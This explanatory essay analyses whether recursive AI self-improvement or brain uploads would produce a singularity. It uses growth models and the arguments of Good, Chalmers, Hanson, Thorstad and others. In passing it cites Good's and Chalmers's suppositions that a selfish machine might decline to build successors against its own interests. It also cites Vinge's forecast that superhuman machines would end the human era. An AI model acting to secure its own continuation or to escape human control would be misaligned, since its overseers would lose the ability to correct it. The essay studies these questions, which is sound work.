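# Would self-improving AI or mind uploading produce a singularity through positive feedback alone?

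## The question, and what positive feedback does by itself

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence brings about change far faster than any before it. Writers have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century, and many versions start from minds that can improve minds. In one version, an AI program good enough at research helps to build a better program, which helps to build a better one, and so on. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Another version starts with uploads. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks as the original did. Engineers could run many copies of an upload, perhaps faster than a living brain, and set them to work on better uploads.

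Human uploads exist only as a proposal. Recursive self-improvement has partly begun, at least in the broad sense used by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026). In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he includes cases where people still do almost all of the work. His minor early examples include AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices.

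People who accept that such loops are possible still disagree about where they lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI, wrote in 1998 that runaway positive feedback defines the singularity. Positive feedback is a process whose output raises its own rate of output, and in his picture smarter minds build smarter minds until human civilisation as we know it is over. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology who had trained as a mathematician, accepted the loop in 2009 but wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* that positive feedback loops "don't produce singularities; they produce exponentials".

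Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, like savings at a fixed interest rate. Hall allowed that some exponentials are very steep. But he pointed out that a human with pencil and paper can already multiply ten-digit numbers that an unaided human can't, and that a human with a search engine does better still. People have always made themselves more intelligent in such ways, and according to Hall the result has been an exponential increase. If self-improving AI or a society of uploads would only add more of the same, then "singularity" would describe a kind of growth that economies have had for a long time.

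Some AI researchers have doubted that the feedback loop can work. Hall (2007) recalls in *Self-improving AI* that, after half a century of failed attempts to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely, the idea had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy". This objection is separate from Hall's 2009 claim, which concerns what follows if the loop works.

### Two meanings of one word

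Part of the disagreement is about the word "singularity". Hall disliked it because in mathematics it implies that something becomes infinite in a finite time, which is hard to achieve under physical laws like ours. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes the same objection in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, the university's technology policy centre. He knows of no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to improve at an infinite rate.

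Hardly anyone expects infinite progress in a finite time. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg, collects nine meanings of "singularity" from the literature and lists this one last, with a note that few, if any, hold it to be plausible. The others include accelerating technological change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's 1965 name for a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement. Sandberg has the opposite worry from Hall, that readers who see the word will assume it must involve an infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the essay from which most later discussion descends, had in mind change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth.

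A mathematical singularity is the finite date at which a growth formula reaches infinity. A singularity, without the adjective, is a period of change of the kind Vinge described, and it need not involve an infinity. Simple arithmetic shows that a growth process can produce either without the other.

### A formula for feedback

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines a person with a steady income from a job and another $500 a year from a bond. Cumulative earnings climb in a straight line. The bond makes the line a little steeper, but one bond is not enough for a strong feedback loop, which would require cumulative earnings to keep raising earning power year after year. A savings account does this to a small degree. In Felten's Princeton CITP post, an account pays 1% a year, so the annual interest grows along with the balance, and the balance doubles about every 70 years.

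A single formula covers both cases. Let A stand for the amount of whatever is growing, which might be money, computing speed or the ability of an AI system. The speed at which A grows depends on how much of it there already is, and a common way to write the dependence is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed of growth. On the right, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p, the growth exponent, sets how strongly the amount A feeds back into the speed. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^p. At p = 0 that factor is 1, so the speed never changes, as with the steady income. At p = 1 the speed doubles, as in the savings account. At p = 2 it quadruples.

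The exponent p also determines how the doubling time changes. Going from 2 to 4 requires twice as much growth as going from 1 to 2, but A is twice as large at each corresponding point, so it grows 2^p times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 2/2^p = 2^(1−p) times as long as the first. The same ratio holds between each later doubling and the one before it.

Suppose that the first doubling takes one year. The whole future of the process then depends on p.

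| Growth exponent p | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | First four doublings (years) | Formula reaches infinity after | Ten doublings take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 times as long | 1, 2, 4, 8 | never | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | never | 75 years |
| 1 | the same time | 1, 1, 1, 1 | never | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 of the time | 1, 0.93, 0.87, 0.81 | 14.9 years | 7.5 years |
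| 1.5 | 0.71 of the time | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 | half the time | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 2 years | 2.0 years |

The date at which the formula reaches infinity is found by adding up the doubling times. At p = 2 the doublings take 1 year, then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and their total never passes 2 years. Infinitely many doublings fit in before that date, so the formula has no finite value when it arrives. If the first doubling takes 1 year and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, all of them together take 1/(1−q) years. Growth is called hyperbolic when its doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite total. In this formula that happens for any p above 1, though at p = 1.1 the total is nearly fifteen years.

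Every row except the first contains positive feedback, since a larger A grows faster whenever p is above zero. Mathematically, Hall's sentence is right about only one row of the table. When p is between 0 and 1, each doubling takes longer than the last despite the feedback. Yudkowsky's sentence is no more accurate without the word "runaway", because plenty of positive feedback never runs away. Knowing that minds can improve minds tells us only that p is positive, which is not enough to decide between Hall and Yudkowsky.

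### Does real growth stay at p = 1?

Exponential growth (p = 1) is very common in growth models because, as Sandberg explains, it results whenever a quantity adds to itself in simple proportion. Economies of scale, which make a larger system more productive per unit, raise p above 1. In a toy case, a research team is made of programs, and both the number of programs and the output of each one rise in proportion to A. The team's output then rises with A², so p is 2. Other effects lower p. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and the easy discoveries tend to come first. The value of p in a real loop is the net result of all these effects, and there is no obvious reason for it to be exactly 1.

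Sceptics reply that growth is rarely faster than exponential in practice. In a later essay, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust*, Hall wrote that just about every actual mechanism for growth is exponential. When something grows faster, he thought, the cause usually lies outside the feedback loop, as when investors rush to buy into a rising market. His market examples of such growth are mostly bubbles. Felten likewise wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time.

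In a comment beneath Felten's Princeton CITP post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over a longer period almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. An extended abstract, *singularity as phase transition* (2011), gives a similar result for six series of data on technology, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. All six are compatible with shrinking doubling times, while a statistical test rejects a constant doubling time in each. The fit doesn't identify the cause, which could be feedback, outside money or a growing number of engineers. Still, a supposed lack of precedent looks like a weak reason to be confident that self-improving AI won't grow faster than exponentially.

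The formula also needs some caution because it fixes the exponent for convenience. Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a mathematical singularity. If the speed of growth is proportional to A times its logarithm, successive doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They become arbitrarily short, but their sum grows without limit, so A does not become infinite at any finite time. In his example, a measure of ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Someone used to the formula with a fixed p would read this as hyperbolic growth, but it would not be hyperbolic if the pattern continued.

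Whether machine intelligence grows exponentially may also depend on the units used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is essentially a logarithm, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord observes that mathematical singularities are less sensitive to the choice of units. If a quantity rises past every limit by some date, its logarithm does too, and switching between the two doesn't change the date.

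### Ceilings, and the size of p

People can use a formula for hyperbolic growth without believing that growth will become infinite on the date it gives. *singularity as phase transition* treats it as obvious that hyperbolic growth must break down before that date, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models disagrees.

Some economists go further and argue that a formula which leads to infinity must be wrong from the start. Sandberg discusses a 2007 paper by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who set two conditions for any plausible account of how knowledge grows. Knowledge must not become infinite at a finite future date, and it must not drop to zero at a finite past date. The formula violates the first condition when p is above 1 and the second when p is below 1. Only p = 1 satisfies both, so economists who reason this way will always find that growth is exponential. Sandberg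 objects that a simplified model need not hold over an infinite span of time. A hyperbolic formula could describe several decades very well and then fail when something it leaves out begins to matter, much as the equations of gravity remain useful although they contain infinities. He seems right, and his objection applies to Hall as well, because the fact that growth cannot continue to infinity is no evidence about how fast it will be before it stops.

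Suppose the process does stop, at a ceiling of ten doublings, which is an increase of about 1,000-fold. As the last column of the table shows, exponential growth reaches the ceiling in 10 years. Growth with p = 1.1 reaches it in about 7.5 years, which is only half the time to its mathematical singularity, and its tenth doubling still takes more than six months. To somebody living through it, this process would differ from an ordinary exponential in finishing early. Growth with p = 2 would feel very different, because it reaches the ceiling after almost exactly 2 years and its tenth doubling takes about 17 hours.

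Only p = 1 lacks a mathematical singularity, but the large gap is between p = 1.1 and p = 2, which both have one. The size of p and the room left to grow matter more than whether the formula contains an infinity. With room for three doublings, an eightfold increase, the times are 3 years for p = 1, 2.8 years for p = 1.1 and 1.75 years for p = 2, so the exponent makes little difference. With room for twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, they are 20 years, 11.2 years and 2 years.

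Ord lists several limits, at quite different levels, that might stop an intelligence explosion. Intelligence itself may have a limit. The limits of silicon chips, of neural networks, or of systems that have to learn from the data people happen to have recorded may be well below that. Weaknesses in the AI system that began the process could stop it before it reached any of these limits. Discussions of the subject tend to assume that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the highest limit, but Ord sees no guarantee of that.

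It is hard to tell from early growth where a ceiling lies. The standard way to model a ceiling is to subtract a braking term, so that dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the level at which growth stops. The proportional growth rate is then k(1 − A/K). If A starts at 1 and K is 1,024, then after seven doublings A is 128 and its growth rate has fallen by only an eighth. With slightly noisy measurements, the growth would still look exponential, even though seven of the ten doublings between 1 and K have already happened. The same is true of hyperbolic growth with a braking term.

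Speed can also have a ceiling. Hall argued this in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 1*, using a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If half of a program's steps must run one after another, any number of extra processors can at most double its speed, because those steps take as long as before. Hall thought that economies behave similarly. A workshop with a computer-controlled lathe gains little when the price of the computer halves every year if the lathe, floor space and power cost the same as before. These are bottlenecks, inputs that improve slowly and so limit the whole process. By the same arithmetic, if AI systems did nine-tenths of the work of research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast.

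If a bottleneck keeps the growth rate from rising above a certain percentage per year, hyperbolic growth becomes exponential growth at that rate. Ord thinks the generation time, which is the time one trip around a feedback loop takes, will impose such a limit, because building and training a new AI system will always take some time. This supports Hall's expectation that growth will eventually be exponential, but it doesn't settle how fast that growth will be.

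### Exponential growth need not be manageable

Felten remarks that exponential growth is very common in nature and society, and that a quantity is not special merely because it grows this way. That is true of the shape of the curve, but the sceptical argument usually also depends on the claim that societies can cope with exponential growth. This claim doesn't follow from the shape, because exponential growth can have any doubling time.

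| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 years | about 5% | 150 years |
| 18 months | about 60% | 15 years |
| 1 year | 100% | 10 years |
| 1 month | about 4,000-fold | 10 months |

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, according to the economist Robin Hanson, whom Hall's Foresight Institute essay quotes. Moore's law, a rule of thumb, has computing power doubling every 18 months. Sceptics appeal to the experience of whole societies living with exponential growth, which comes from the slower rates at the top of the table. Moore's law was much faster, but it applied to one industry, while the rest of the economy continued at its own pace.

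Exponential growth (p = 1) can cause trouble because many human institutions run on schedules that growth does not speed up. If a government has a four-year term and the economy doubles every 15 years, the economy is about 20% larger by the end of the term. With a one-year doubling time it is 16 times as large, and the government has inherited a budget, a tax code and an electricity grid designed for an economy a sixteenth the size. With a one-month doubling time it would grow about 280 trillion-fold, so another limit would presumably stop the growth long before the next election.

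Hall's own illustration supports the same point, although he used it to show how rare mathematical singularities are. He imagined the whole Earth turning into solid uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The explosion would kill everyone, even though, as he correctly observed, it would follow a simple exponential.

His forecast for the economy is milder but still startling. In the passage that Hall quotes, Hanson guessed that a new mode of growth might multiply the growth rate by between 60 and 250, as earlier transitions had done, so that the economy would double every week to every month. (These figures don't quite match, since speeding up a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 gives three months to three weeks.) Hall found this hard to believe. He disliked the assumption that each historical jump in growth should be about as large as the last, because a series of such jumps leads to a mathematical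 singularity. He assumed shrinking jumps instead, which gave him a 15-fold speed-up and a doubling time of one year. He called the reasoning a shot in the dark, which seems fair, since he chose the shrinking jumps partly to avoid an infinity.

Hall, though, was predicting that world economic growth would rise from about 5% a year to between 70% and 100% over roughly a decade, sometime between the 2020s and the 2040s. If the economy then doubled every year, it would grow 1,000-fold in ten years, which would take a century and a half at today's pace. Hall wanted to call this the second half of the information technology revolution, but it looks much like a singularity by Vinge's standard or anyone else's. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less in substance than their two sentences suggest, and much of their remaining disagreement is about how fast growth ends up and how abruptly it gets there.

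In his later essay for the Foresight Institute, Hall noted that a shift from one exponential to a steeper one requires a period of faster-than-exponential growth, which appears on a logarithmic graph as a curve joining two straight lines. Ord's subsequent analysis describes much the same sequence for AI. Progress begins at the exponential pace of human research, accelerates as AI systems take over more of the work, settles into a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally levels off. A hyperbola might fit the data well during the acceleration, but it would not describe the growth that follows.

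Even a one-time speedup in AI research could be dangerous. Suppose AI systems made research ten times as fast but did not otherwise change the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord, whose paper argues that mathematical singularities are harder to reach than recent models imply, warns that this alone might be dangerously fast, because safety work and public understanding of the technology could fall behind.

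### Four questions for any loop

The outcome depends on particulars that the arithmetic does not supply, though the arithmetic does help identify which ones to look for. Four questions can be tried first on Hall's uranium example.

1. What feeds back into what? In uranium, neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The answer should leave out whatever comes from elsewhere. Hall expected investors to pour money into AI once it became useful, and progress bought in that way can accelerate without any AI system having improved another.

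2. What growth followed, or would follow? This means the growth exponent and also the doubling time, since a steep exponential can outrun a gentle hyperbola. The chain reaction has p = 1 and a doubling time far below a thousandth of a second.

3. What slowed the growth, or could slow it? A bomb blows its own fuel apart and so ends the reaction, with much of the uranium often unused. Elsewhere the brake may be a ceiling, a bottleneck or a generation time that will not shrink further, and the important thing is how many doublings come before it takes hold.

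4. What may each side conclude? From the uranium Hall may conclude that violent positive feedback can be exponential throughout. Yudkowsky may conclude that an exponential can be over before anyone has time to respond to it. Neither may carry the result over to minds without evidence that they share the features that produced it.

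## Good's 1965 argument that machines would design better machines

The British statistician I. J. Good thought that each round of machine design would produce a machine better at design than its maker, unlike a chain reaction, in which each neutron is only as good at splitting atoms as the one before it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur.

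Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the steps in more detail. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton or better. They could educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a footnote he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", a definition that concerns only speed and involves no infinity.

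Most later writers quote the version that Good (1965) gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The core of it is three sentences long and comes to this:

1. Somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
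4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it. People design machines by thinking, so by his definition an ultraintelligent machine would design them better than any person could.

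In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the step needed to show that the machine could design something better than itself. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can't be better than the best machine people can design. But the machine is a better designer than people, so it can design something better than that best machine, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every machine after that.

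An endless series of improvements does not guarantee an explosion, because the improvements might shrink. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series is smarter than its maker, but if the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. If every gain were 10%, the forty-ninth generation would be a hundred times as intelligent as the machine that began the series.

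Good's argument therefore assumes, without saying so, that each gain in intelligence leads to a further gain at least as large in percentage terms. Intelligence could still grow without limit under a slightly weaker assumption, such as gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, where the nth generation gains 10% divided by n. But a hundredfold increase would then take around 60 billion billion generations, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

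Good came closest to supplying the premise when he answered the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because having children was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. This is a guess about the cost of one step, from human level to well above it, and later steps could cost much more.

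Good saw possible obstacles. In the 1962 essay he considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not, and he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, like an overgrown business. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. According to an editor's note in the same essay, some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. Much of the later criticism of Good develops this point by applying it to the problem of making machines more intelligent.

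### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers wanted a version of the argument in which an opponent would have to say which premise was false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

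- There will be AI before long (by which he means within centuries).
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to each premise and to the conclusion.

Chalmers supports the step from AI to AI+ with the idea of an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary programs and learning algorithms are probably extendible. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is only a more accurate copy of the same person. Uploads might still speed up progress, since large groups of them on fast hardware could look for another method, and engineers might learn to modify them. But on Chalmers's account, uploading alone does not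 produce the smarter-than-human machine that Good's argument starts from.

Good's argument covers the step from AI+ to AI++, and Chalmers supplies its missing premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He points out that the thesis need hold only for some type of system we can build, and only for a limited number of generations. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation gains 10%, forty-nine generations are enough. A sceptic who attacks the thesis must therefore show that it fails before machines reach AI++, since Good's argument allows it to fail later.

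The argument also doesn't require a single thing called intelligence. Programming ability would be enough, if better programmers could write systems that programmed even better than they did. Other abilities would grow too only if they were correlated with programming ability, or with the ability to build systems that have them. Chalmers finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for the capacity to be happy.

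He sorts the possible obstacles into three groups:

- Structural obstacles would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself. Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, people may fall short of the level needed to create anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- Correlation obstacles would leave the self-amplifying capacity cut off from everything people care about. Machines might become superb at designing machines and no better at science or politics.
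- Manifestation obstacles would stop systems from using a capacity that they have.

Only the manifestation obstacles count as defeaters in Chalmers's sense. If anything that prevented a singularity were a defeater, his conclusion would be close to trivial. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature stop because some resource runs out. Other defeaters are motivational. People may not want to create AI+, governments may forbid it, or AI+ systems may decide that creating successors is against their own interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind.

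Chalmers shows, without any measurement, that superintelligence follows if the proportionality thesis holds for enough generations and no defeater arises, but his reconstruction can't establish the thesis itself. He admits that its truth depends on the scale used, because a measure of intelligence on which the argument works can almost always be rescaled, perhaps by taking logarithms, into one on which it fails. He restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitions well enough, but intuition seems poorly suited to telling a 10% improvement in a machine from a 5% one.

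### Hanson's engineer

Robin Hanson had attacked the same premise in 1998, twelve years before Chalmers named it. He suspected that some people who expect an explosion picture a single engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter. They treat intelligence as a productivity multiplier, so that a smarter engineer finishes the same mental task sooner, and they assume that each 1% improvement is as hard as the last. Hanson agreed that on these assumptions the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. But the task may get harder, because if the engineer begins with the easiest improvements, only harder ones remain.

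He gave several examples. Students become smarter as they learn, and they also learn how to learn. But schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so further schooling eventually adds less to productivity. Factory workers improve with practice, but usually at a slowing rate that follows a power law. Average IQ scores rose substantially but steadily over the twentieth century as the world found better ways to think and teach. Computers made engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design tasks became harder as the engineers became smarter.

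Hanson also argued from economics that if thinkers become smarter or faster once, some kinds of production become cheaper once and world output jumps. This is no reason to expect a higher growth rate afterwards. He allowed that growth rates may rise with the size of the world economy, but that effect would have been at work for millennia, so by itself it is no reason to expect more than the acceleration already visible in history.

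Suppose the engineer's first 1% improvement takes a month. About 70 such improvements double the engineer's ability. Each one makes the engineer 1% faster but may also make the next improvement harder.

| Each 1% gain makes the next one harder by | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 51 months | 25 months | 13 months | 8.4 years |
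| 0.5% | 59 months | 42 months | 30 months | 16 years |
| 1% | 70 months | 70 months | 70 months | 58 years |
| 2% | 100 months | 200 months | 398 months | 8,300 years |

The top row is the picture that Hanson criticised. At 2% the task gets harder faster than the engineer improves, and progress slows to a crawl. At 0.5% it gets harder more slowly than the engineer improves, and the process still runs away, reaching infinity on paper after about 17 years. (From top to bottom, the growth exponent p is about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.)

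Hanson needs no data to show that Good's conclusion doesn't follow from Good's premises. To show that the conclusion is false, he would need to know that difficulty rises at least as fast as ability. It isn't enough that easy improvements come first, because that is also true at 0.5%.

His examples suggest the lower half of the table, but most fit loosely. A factory worker who gets quicker with practice isn't designing a better worker. Most people in the generations with higher IQ scores did not work on raising IQ scores. And an IQ score places people relative to others who took the test, so we can't infer from a steady rise in points that research ability rose steadily too. The computer engineers fit best, because their tools help design the next tools. A constant pace would put them in the 1% row. But the number of engineers was also growing, so the difficulty must have risen faster than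 their tools improved their abilities, which is worse for Good's argument.

### What evolution spent on human brains

Yudkowsky, who debated these matters with Hanson in 2008, replied to arguments of this kind at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He treats Good's thesis as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking a mind gets back when it spends its thinking on better brains, faster computers or better algorithms. He proposes that each side write down the return curves it expects, so that people can check them against history.

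Yudkowsky relies most on the history of human ancestors. Natural selection built the human brain by small modifications, without becoming any cleverer itself. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones if brains had quickly become harder to improve. A human brain is also only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans can do many things that chimpanzees can't do at all. He infers that, at least up to the human level, large practical gains in cognition did not require exponentially growing amounts of optimisation.

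In one respect, this evidence fits Good's argument better than Hanson's does. Good was writing about machines that could change their own design. Evolution changed the brain's design, whereas schooling and practice improve what people do with a brain whose basic design stays the same.

In an intelligence explosion, a designer whose effort grows in proportion to its own ability takes the place of natural selection. If evolution's constant effort added the same absolute amount of ability every million years, such a designer would improve exponentially. If it added the same percentage, the designer would be in the top row of the table. We can't determine which is right from the fossil record, because it preserves skull sizes and there is no agreed scale for the animals' abilities.

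Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time, perhaps because cleverness was more useful in larger social groups, in which case later steps could have been quick despite being harder. Yudkowsky devotes a section to anthropic bias, the problem that only a lineage that reached human intelligence can ask how hard it was to get there, so our ancestors may have been unusually lucky. The evolutionary record also ends at the human level, so applying it to machines far above that level requires extrapolation. Evolution does give some reason to doubt that brains became sharply harder to improve on the way to ours, but I would not use it to estimate a growth exponent.

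### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The most detailed sceptical reply from a philosopher is David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines will soon reach the human level, though some critics deny these claims. He disputes only the claim that a sustained period of accelerating growth will quickly make self-improving machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

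Thorstad first argues that very fast growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. The strength of this argument depends on how unlikely one already thought such growth was. By his figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, which is about 25 doublings. That growth was in hardware and depended on ever larger investment, but it shows that a technology can grow exponentially for decades.

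Thorstad's next argument generalises Hanson's. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, because the ones that remain are deeper down and harder to fool. In the 1950s the US regulator approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that cleverer researchers would not escape the problem, because it comes from the difficulty of the ideas that remain.

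His most relevant example is from computing. Between 1971 and 2014, researchers kept Moore's law going although their productivity fell 18-fold. This decline is less damaging to Good's argument than it looks, because it was spread over about 21 doublings in the number of transistors, so each doubling made the next only about 15% harder. If research ability had doubled whenever the number of transistors did, growth would have fallen between the top two rows of Hanson's table, well within the range that produces runaway growth.

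Research ability did nothing like this. Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially but performance only linearly. If each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount of ability, the percentage gain shrinks every time and soon falls below 15%. Thorstad's argument about ideas is therefore much stronger with this one than alone.

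But whether growth is linear depends on the units, and the survey used Elo ratings for chess and Go. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to supply a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible one. For Good's loop, though, the useful measure is how much more AI research a better system gets done, which Elo ratings don't capture.

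Thorstad's remaining two arguments concern bottlenecks and physical limits. Even if software improves itself, somebody must still mine materials, build factories and generate power, and one slow process can hold up the rest. Chip factories already cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to think that growth will slow at some point, but they don't show when. Thorstad quotes two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set a minimum target of 100 to 1,000 times the human level, or seven to ten doublings. Whether a bottleneck would limit growth before the seventh doubling or after the tenth depends on the particular factories and programs.

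Thorstad is most convincing about the evidence that defenders have offered. Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it provides little evidence about growth over many generations. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves, which Good's loop requires.

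Thorstad makes a similar reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides the problem in two:

rate of intelligence growth = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of intelligence requires, which is roughly what Hanson meant by the difficulty of the task. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because the first upload might be easy to improve. Engineers could simplify the simulation of its neurons to make it run faster, or emulate the brains of other people. Thorstad accepts that such improvements might come quickly at first, but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. He notes that Bostrom himself expects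 diminishing returns.

This leaves the proportionality thesis with little support but doesn't show that it is false. Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. His general arguments don't seem to me enough to justify that, because they are all compatible with difficulty rising by half a percent for each 1% gain.

### A weaker claim, and a test of the strong one

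In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini answer the recent philosophical critics. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety but has considerably stronger arguments for it and weaker objections against it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. According to its abstract, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

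A small change to Chalmers's series of shrinking gains shows why this reply has force. Suppose the first generation gains 100% instead of 10%, and each later gain is half the one before. The proportionality thesis fails immediately, and the series levels off at a little under five times its starting point. But the first four generations are enough for a fourfold increase. If each took three months, AI systems would become four times as capable within a year, by whatever measure the series uses, and then almost stop improving. Thorstad would be right that there was no explosion, but the people living through that year might still be worried.

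Davidson and Kirk-Giannini also defend the strong version, using empirical evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur. By default, the number of AI researchers in the model rises in proportion to the effective computing power available to run them. A critic objected that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two people, because each person brings different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied with the case of Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Copies of Ava would arrive without new ideas, but they could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people must eventually settle for weaker ones. The critic accepted that a few copies might raise output roughly in proportion, but he thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. A laboratory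 could test how much copies help by doubling the number of AI researchers it runs and measuring how much more research gets done.

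## The 1998 debate over Vinge's singularity

In 1998, Hanson organised a debate about an essay by Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University. Hanson's objection to the self-improving engineer and Yudkowsky's claim that runaway positive feedback defines the singularity both come from that debate.

Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said it would surprise him if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but as of 2026 the wider range is still open. He saw four routes: computers might "wake up", a large network might do so together with its users, the link between people and their computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists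 might find ways to improve the brain. The first three routes depended on better hardware, which had improved so steadily for decades that Vinge was willing to name dates.

Vinge used an analogy to argue for what would follow. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests every change in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people had left the animals. He also expected these machines to create even more intelligent machines in even less time. He called this "an exponential runaway", although a series of steps that keep getting shorter would be faster than exponential. The result would be so strange that he and other science-fiction writers felt they faced an opaque wall across the future.

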